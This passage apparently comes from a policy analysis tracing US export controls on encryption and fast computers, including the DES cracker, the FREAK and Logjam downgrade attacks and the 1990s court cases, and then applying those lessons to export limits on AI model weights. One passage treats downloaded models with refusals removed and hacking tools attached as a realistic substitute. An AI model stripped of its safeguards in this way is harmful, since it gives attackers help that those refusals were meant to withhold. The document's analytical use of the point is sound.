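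The committee wanted the government to relax export controls progressively but not abolish them. It recommended that products with 56-bit DES be easy to export if the maker gave the government full technical details in confidence, and that the permitted key length rise as computers improved. The remaining controls would "buy time" for intelligence agencies to adjust to being able to read less.

The committee preferred DES to something stronger partly because cryptographers had studied it in public for 20 years without finding a serious shortcut for breaking it. It also judged that DES would probably be good enough for most purposes for another decade, since only very well-funded and determined organisations could break it by trying keys.

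### How quickly DES fell

That forecast held for two years. On 15 July 1998, a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a small civil liberties group, won a public contest by breaking a DES message in 56 hours. EFF had built it in under a year for less than $250,000, using an ordinary personal computer to control a large array of custom chips. The previous record was 39 days, set by tens of thousands of computers linked over the internet. The EFF machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after trying about a quarter of all possible keys. An average search would have taken just under five days.

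The machine tested about 100,000 times as many keys per second as the MIT student's computer had two and a half years earlier, for about three times the price. The comparison is rough because the two attacked different ciphers, but ordinary improvement in computers over that period would explain only about a threefold increase. Most of the gain came from chips built only to test DES keys. The committee had accounted for the cost of special hardware but still overestimated how much money an attacker would need.

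Diffie pointed out that the machine mattered more than the earlier internet projects because nobody can use tens of thousands of volunteers' computers to read a stolen message in secret. In January 1999, the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers together cut the record to 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF, 1999).

In 1998, the government dropped its conditions on exports of 56-bit encryption two months after a small charity had shown that it could break such encryption. The timing made it hard to dispel critics' long-held suspicion that officials approved only encryption the NSA could already read. The National Research Council's committee had disliked this argument, because anyone who accepts it will reject every key length the government allows.

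### Foreign encryption products

Critics of the export controls often cited a product count by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, as evidence that encryption was available abroad. By 30 March 1996 the company had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. In December 1997 it reported that 281 foreign and 466 American products used DES.

The count is weak evidence of quality. Trusted Information Systems had obtained fewer than 10% of the products and knew the rest from brochures. The National Research Council's committee read some of the foreign brochures and found serious mistakes. One British product accepted only letters and digits in passwords, ignored case, and recommended at least six characters. There are about 2.2 billion (36^6) passwords of exactly six such characters, so an attacker could test them all in about 1/500 of the time needed to test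 every key of the 40-bit software that Americans were allowed to export. But the committee saw no reason to think that specialised American security products were better on average.

The more important gap was in everyday software. Most people don't buy encryption separately; they use whatever comes with their browser, email program or spreadsheet. A January 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign maker. Both agencies had an interest in that result, but the committee, which did not, also found that very few foreign companies offered products with encryption built in. Foreign encryption was therefore available to a bank or an army willing to install a special product, but much less available to an ordinary office.

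### From Wassenaar to the rules of 2000

The Clinton administration still hoped other countries would adopt similar limits. In 1998 it persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, to exempt mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, which implied that members would control anything stronger. But each member decides how to apply the group's control list, and some had never restricted encryption exports.

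European support soon weakened. An April 1999 report for the European Parliament described Echelon, a surveillance network run by the United States and other English-speaking countries, and said the network targeted major commercial communication channels. The United States denied passing secrets to American companies, but European governments now had their own reason to want encryption that the NSA couldn't break.

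In Congress, a bill to loosen the controls, the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act, had passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it in 1999 and was heading for a vote. On 16 September, the administration announced that it would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau note that this gave industry much the same result as the bill but left the executive branch free to decide what came next, which a law would not have done. Vice President Gore, who was running for President, also needed support from Silicon Valley.

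The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000, and key length largely stopped mattering for exports. After a single government review, a company could export a "retail" product, meaning one it sold widely and didn't customise for each buyer. If the company heard nothing within 30 days, it could ship. Anyone who published open-source encryption software online only had to notify the government.

Many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, as did some products for protecting large communications networks. Diffie and Landau call this arrangement "a clever compromise", because national communications systems are what American intelligence most wants to intercept. In June 2000, the European Union went further and ended controls on exports among its members and to close partners. The United States followed on 17 July, dropping the licence requirement for exports to EU countries and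 several other allies but keeping the technical review.

The compromise survived the attacks of 11 September 2001. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption a few weeks later, but he found no support in the Bush administration or among his colleagues, and quietly gave up.

### Code as speech

Meanwhile, two professors argued in court that the controls violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed a munitions licence to export the source code, a paper describing the method, or instructions in English. He sued in February 1995.

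A district court ruled for Bernstein against the State Department's rules in 1996 and against the Commerce Department's in 1997. The government appealed, and on 6 May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the second decision by two to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It found that requiring them to get a licence before publishing was a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. It also found that the licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and gave rejected applicants no way to go to court.

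The government mainly argued that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can control a computer without informing anybody. The majority replied that a computer can't run source code until another program translates it, and that people write source code partly for other people to read. It added that speech doesn't lose its protection just because it also performs a function.

The opinion had legal force for less than five months. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the January 2000 rules came out before the rehearing took place. The case went back to the district court. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer said that officials would not enforce several parts of the rules then in effect (Bernstein, 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*). The judge then dismissed the case because Bernstein no longer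 faced a definite enough threat of enforcement.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but would need a licence to export an electronic copy. He lost in the district court, but on 4 April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges also said that national security can sometimes outweigh that protection, and that courts should consider what the code does when weighing the two. They did not rule on whether the controls were lawful, and sent the case back for a decision on the new rules.

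So no final court ruling ended the controls. The cases probably still added to the pressure, because a loss in the Supreme Court could have ended the government's power to control source code at all. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) accuses the government of relaxing the rules "whenever they looked about to be struck down". The order of events fits that claim, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the government relaxed the rules because Congress was about to act.

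### Lost sales

American software companies said the controls helped their foreign rivals, but their trade groups gave very different estimates of the damage. One cited a survey that had found $160 million in known losses in 1993, less than 0.1% of the roughly $193 billion in sales by American information technology companies that year. Another said in 1993 that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk, or 3% to 5% of those sales.

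The National Research Council's committee couldn't say which was closer, and it couldn't estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Customers who reject an American product seldom give a single reason, and those who never ask for an offer leave no record. It is also unclear how much of the price to count when a company loses the sale of a whole office system because the encryption is too weak.

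Some individual losses were large. One company told the committee's industry witnesses that it had lost a third of its revenue because it couldn't sell DES products to a foreign firm. But by 1996 the industry had not suffered the general loss of market share it feared, and American companies still made more than half of the world's information technology sales. The committee thought that loss could happen quickly once demand took off, because organisations rarely switch suppliers after building their systems around one supplier's software.

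### Weak encryption at home, FREAK and Logjam

The controls also left Americans with weaker protection, although no law limited the encryption they could use. Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States, but the version it offered online had only 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it too. Downloading was easier, so most Americans used the weak version. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption and leave it to American customers to replace it with something stronger.

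Some of this weakness outlasted the rules by 15 years. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on which ciphers to use. In the 1990s, the designers of the protocol for this, first called SSL and later TLS, included deliberately weak "export" options so that American software could legally communicate with foreign customers. TLS 1.0 still contained them in 1999 (Adrian 2016, *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*), and many servers kept supporting them long after they were needed.

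In March 2015, researchers announced a way to exploit this, which they called FREAK. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a public Wi-Fi router, intercepts the browser's request for strong encryption and changes it into a request for export encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit public key, the longest the 1992 conditions allowed. The browser should reject this key because it didn't request export encryption, but many browsers had a bug that made them accept it. The attacker then factors the key, finding the two prime numbers that multiply to produce it. By 2015 this took only hours on rented computers. The attacker can then use these numbers to read the encrypted traffic.

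Censys' *The FREAK Attack* found that on 3 March 2015, 36.7% of HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trusted were at risk. Among the million most popular websites, 9.6% were at risk.

A second flaw, Logjam, became public that May. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains that it affects Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on keys. The attacker again downgrades the connection to a 512-bit export version. Breaking that version depends mostly on a large prime number that the server uses, and a great many servers used the same one. An attacker who did the slow calculation once for that prime could then break individual connections quickly. The researchers did this for the most common prime, which let them downgrade connections to 80% of the servers that supported this export option.

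The export rules and poor maintenance share responsibility for both flaws. Critics blame the rules, and *Attack of the week* (2015) describes the old ciphers as living on "like zombies". The rules are the reason the weak options existed, and they also set the 512-bit length. But the software industry had 15 years to remove the options after the government stopped requiring them, and FREAK also needed a bug in the browsers. The number of people who lost data this way is unknown, because the researchers measured who was vulnerable and not who had been attacked.

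### How much delay the controls bought

The National Research Council's committee concluded that the export controls were mainly meant to slow the spread of strong encryption and to let the government watch and influence what companies were building. The government didn't expect to stop encryption for good. Senior intelligence officials told the committee that their ability to read foreign messages would decline in the long run whatever they did. So the eventual spread of strong encryption doesn't by itself mean the policy failed.

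Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, write that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. But for roughly the first 25 of those years, hardly any civilians wanted encryption, so the controls had little to restrict. The policy wasn't really tested until the late 1970s, when researchers started publishing strong encryption methods and businesses started connecting their computers.

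The evidence from that later period still suggests that the controls caused some delay. The committee found that they had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of encryption worldwide, because American products dominated the market and foreign companies had not filled the gap. The FBI told the committee that the controls may well have also slowed sales inside the United States. For Netscape's browser, one of the most widely used programs of the decade, the delay was roughly four years. Americans could buy the 128-bit version by February 1996, while most foreign customers had to wait until the rules changed in January 2000.

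It is harder to say how much more encryption people would have used without the controls. Even in the United States, where people could legally buy any kind, few used it in the mid-1990s. Comparing Americans with people abroad understates the effect of the controls, because they had also weakened the products sold in the United States. But Diffie and Landau write that even at the start of the 21st century, encryption protected only a minuscule share of the world's communications. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of building encryption into existing systems, and partly to the fact that it costs a lot to set up and brings little benefit until nearly everyone uses it. Those obstacles would have slowed its spread under any export policy.

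The delay also mostly affected people who relied on ordinary commercial software, including businesses, private citizens and the governments of poorer countries. Major powers designed their own ciphers, which the committee described as unbreakable for all practical purposes, and a careful criminal could download PGP. Some users of commercial software were legitimate intelligence targets, but the controls left many exposed to thieves as well as to the NSA. Outsiders cannot judge whether the messages the NSA read in those years were worth that exposure, because the agency has never published a full account of what it learned from them.

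## Export limits on computer speed, and what carries over to AI models

US export limits on fast computers are a closer precedent for compute thresholds than US limits on encryption keys. Foreign governments could use fast computers to design weapons, simulate nuclear explosions or break codes. Companies therefore needed a licence to export a computer above a set speed, but ordinary computers kept passing that speed.

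Until 2006, officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The early controls were fairly simple because only a few supercomputers existed and American companies had made almost all of them (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). From 1996, the limit depended on the buyer's country. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while Iran, Iraq and Libya could buy almost nothing. About 50 countries that Washington considered risky, including China, Russia and India, could buy computers up to a limit, which was lower for military buyers until August 2000. The table's figures for 1996 to 2002 are the limits for civilian buyers in those countries.

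| Date | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops |
| March 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops (previously 29) |

The limit stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in the next two and a half.

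### Faster chips and clusters

In August 2000, the fastest mass-market chip ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The White House expected eight-chip computers with 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so it set the limit just above that, at 28,000 MTOPS. The limit lasted five months. By 2004, a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rule many home computers would have needed an export licence for China.

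Buyers could also link many small computers into a cluster. By May 1999, people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Roughly 20 of the fastest mass-market chips of August 2000 would match that speed, ignoring any speed lost in linking them, and a buyer needed no licence for any of them. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said people in China and India knew how to build clusters, though running one took a lot of manual work.

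Some buyers evaded the rules. A Russian nuclear weapons centre obtained 16 IBM computers without a licence, and moving them to a commercial site took two years of negotiations. China allowed no inspections of exported computers until 1998. By January 2002, American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers that were no longer fast enough to be controlled.

### What the auditors criticised

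Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), judged the system "ineffective" in December 2000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) objected mainly that the rules covered single machines but not clusters. It also found MTOPS a poor measure of a single machine, because it depended mostly on the chip's clock speed and left out how fast the machine could fetch data from memory. Actual performance could differ from the MTOPS figure by a factor of two.

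The law required the President to tell Congress what military uses a higher limit would allow and how those uses would affect national security. GAO counted 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The President's August 2000 report covered 22 of them and didn't assess how any of them would affect national security. Officials had based the new limit on the speed of the computers that industry expected to sell widely within six months. Of the 172 applications, 47 had run on computers with speeds between the old limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new limit of 28,000. That doesn't prove they needed such fast computers, since engineers had designed the F-22, America's most advanced fighter plane, on a 958 MTOPS machine.

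Industry forecasts could also be wrong. The 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS was based on a prediction that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips would soon be widely available. IT World Canada reported that GAO surveyed ten companies and found only one with such a server.

President Clinton came to favour ending the controls, and said in January 2001 that they were not based on any meaningful standard. But a 1997 law required him to keep them, and in 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that requirement.

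### Replacing MTOPS

The Commerce Department's export office replaced the measure in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS made cheap mass-market chips look too similar to specialised supercomputers. The new measure counts only 64-bit operations, the high-precision kind used in scientific simulation:

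weighted teraflops = weight × peak speed in trillions of 64-bit operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. It is 0.3 for other machines, which tend to perform worse on important scientific problems. The 2006 limit of 0.75 therefore allowed 0.83 trillion operations per second on a vector machine and 2.5 trillion on other machines. Officials chose 0.75 partly because China already had powerful clusters built from ordinary parts.

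The limit still became outdated under a better formula. By 2022, ordinary business servers were approaching the limit of 29 weighted teraflops. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it to 70 to leave room for a few years' growth.

The 2006 formula left out operations on shorter numbers because they inflated the scores of cheap chips. The formula suits nuclear simulation, but it is a poor measure of a computer's value for AI because AI training now relies mostly on operations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The United States wrote separate limits for AI chips when it began restricting them in 2022.

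### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security applied a numerical limit to AI models themselves. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world. The limit was 10^26 FLOP of training compute, which the Bureau considered a reasonable proxy for performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

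Like the computer rules of 1996, the 2025 rule treated countries differently. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could have sent model weights to most of the world without a licence if they met security conditions. Foreign customers could still have used the models online, because the rule restricted only where companies stored the weights.

The rule had what amounted to a built-in foreign availability test. It exempted open-weight models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that it also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even one that had used more than 10^26 FLOP.

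The result of such a test depends heavily on how officials compare the models. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 in January 2026, despite using far less training compute. Officials comparing capability would have freed Grok 4's weights from control that month, while officials comparing training compute would have kept them controlled even though people could already download a model that was just as good.

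On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with countries outside the favoured group. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct. The rule therefore left no evidence of how well such controls work.

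### How AI models compare

| | Encryption in the 1990s | Fast computers | AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Almost free | Someone must build each machine | Almost free for anyone who has the weights |
| Creating the first one | One programmer wrote PGP | Large companies built supercomputers; universities could build clusters | About $700 million for 10^27 FLOP at 2024 prices |
| Foreign availability | Good for specialist products, poor for everyday software | Japanese supercomputers, and clusters almost anywhere | Open-weight models, 4 to 7 months behind in cyber |
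| Does the number track the danger? | Closely, if the cipher had no flaws | Roughly, for single machines | Poorly; efficiency varies about 41-fold between models |
| Harm to defenders | Weaker protection for ordinary users | Little direct harm | Slower repairs, but also fewer tools for attackers |
| Free speech | Two appeals panels treated source code as speech | Rarely an issue for hardware | No clear ruling on weights |

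A flagship model is very expensive to create but easy to copy. The 1.5-terabyte compressed version of Kimi K3 would take less than three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Export controls on a model therefore work only while its weights stay private.

Chips give governments more control over training than they ever had over encryption. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for nearly eight months, and nobody can replace those with 20 chips from a computer shop. Nor can developers avoid a compute threshold by splitting the work among many machines, which did get around the computer limits. Chip scarcity is less help against cheap models, because the same 10,000 chips could train the earlier 50-billion-parameter example, at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, in two weeks.

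Officials raised the export limits on computer speed because faster machines had become common, but a compute threshold would have to fall to keep covering a given dangerous capability.

The case for restricting AI is stronger than it was for encryption. Encryption mainly protects the person using it, so weak export versions left their users exposed. A capable AI model can find security flaws for attackers as well as for people who want to fix them. Companies that host a model can also refuse particular requests, which encryption exporters could not do.

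The free-speech argument is probably weaker for model weights than for source code. The judges in Bernstein's case protected source code largely because people write and read it to exchange ideas, and nobody can read billions of weights that way. A court might still protect a researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them. The 2025 rule exempted open-weight models, which largely avoided this question. A limit on access to a hosted model doesn't restrict publication, so it would raise different legal issues.

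### How writers have used the comparison

The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models prompted several comparisons with encryption. In *The Crypto Wars Are Back, This Time Over AI Models*, the security vendor Corgea argues that such a restriction "binds the law-abiding first" while the capability spreads anyway. Zhipu's release of GLM-5.2 a day after the order fits that argument. But Corgea concedes that a hosted model has "a real chokepoint", which makes restrictions on it easier to enforce than restrictions on encryption were.

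Controls on encryption lasted more than twenty years after researchers published the main ideas behind public-key cryptography. *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, from ISACA, an association of technology professionals, nevertheless takes the parallel with encryption as a sign that the restrictions won't last. The order did end after 18 days, but the history of encryption is a poor reason to expect that.

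The security firm LMG Security (2026) concludes that a ban "transfers a capability rather than eliminating it", and advises companies to assume that attackers already have equivalent AI. That assumption is prudent for planning defences, but it wasn't accurate in 2026. The open-weight Kimi K3, for example, completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack far less often than the closed GPT-5.6 Sol. Encryption controls had also delayed the spread of encryption, not only moved it abroad.

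Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims and let defensive AI tools spread. The export controls on computers covered many harmless machines for too long, but governments responded by raising and redesigning the limit, and they were still using one in 2023.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who also cite the retreat on encryption, make a better-supported argument that a government seeking lasting control has to keep widening its restrictions. After clusters undermined the computer limits, one proposal was to restrict the switches and cables that link computers. Critics replied that other countries already sold this equipment cheaply.

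Supporters of controls have also overstated what controls can do. The Bureau wrote in a 2025 rule that export controls could "effectively regulate the global diffusion of advanced AI models", but the rule exempted every model that anyone could download. Eighteen months later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. It scored about 8 points higher than o3, a closed model that OpenAI released three months after the rule.

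### Lessons that still apply

Any numerical limit needs a fixed date for review. When officials rewrote the computer rules in 2006, they found a 500-MTOPS level that earlier revisions had repeatedly overlooked. Another level, for anti-terrorism controls, was still 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 chip, when an ordinary desktop was at least 1,000 times faster. Reviews also have to be quick. Part of the increase announced in July 1999 had to wait six months for Congress, and took effect on the day the White House announced the next increase.

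A foreign availability test should compare a restricted model with the best substitute an attacker could put together, including a downloaded model with its refusals removed and hacking tools attached. GAO criticized officials for comparing only single machines and not clusters. The test should also rely on products that exist, since the 32-chip servers show how unreliable a forecast can be. By October 2026, such a test would probably have found little reason to restrict cyber help at the level of GPT-5.4, but a much better reason to restrict it at the level of GPT-6 Astra.

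If the purpose of a control is delay, the government should say so and explain how people will use the time. The 2025 rule partly did this. It was meant to give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread around the world, but it didn't estimate how long that would take. When officials restrict a model that is good at hacking, they could name the software that most needs repair, who will repair it and when the restriction ends. If much of the software were still unpatched on that date, they would need to find out whether its maintainers lacked time or, as with many of the flaws found through Project Glasswing, lacked people to do the work.
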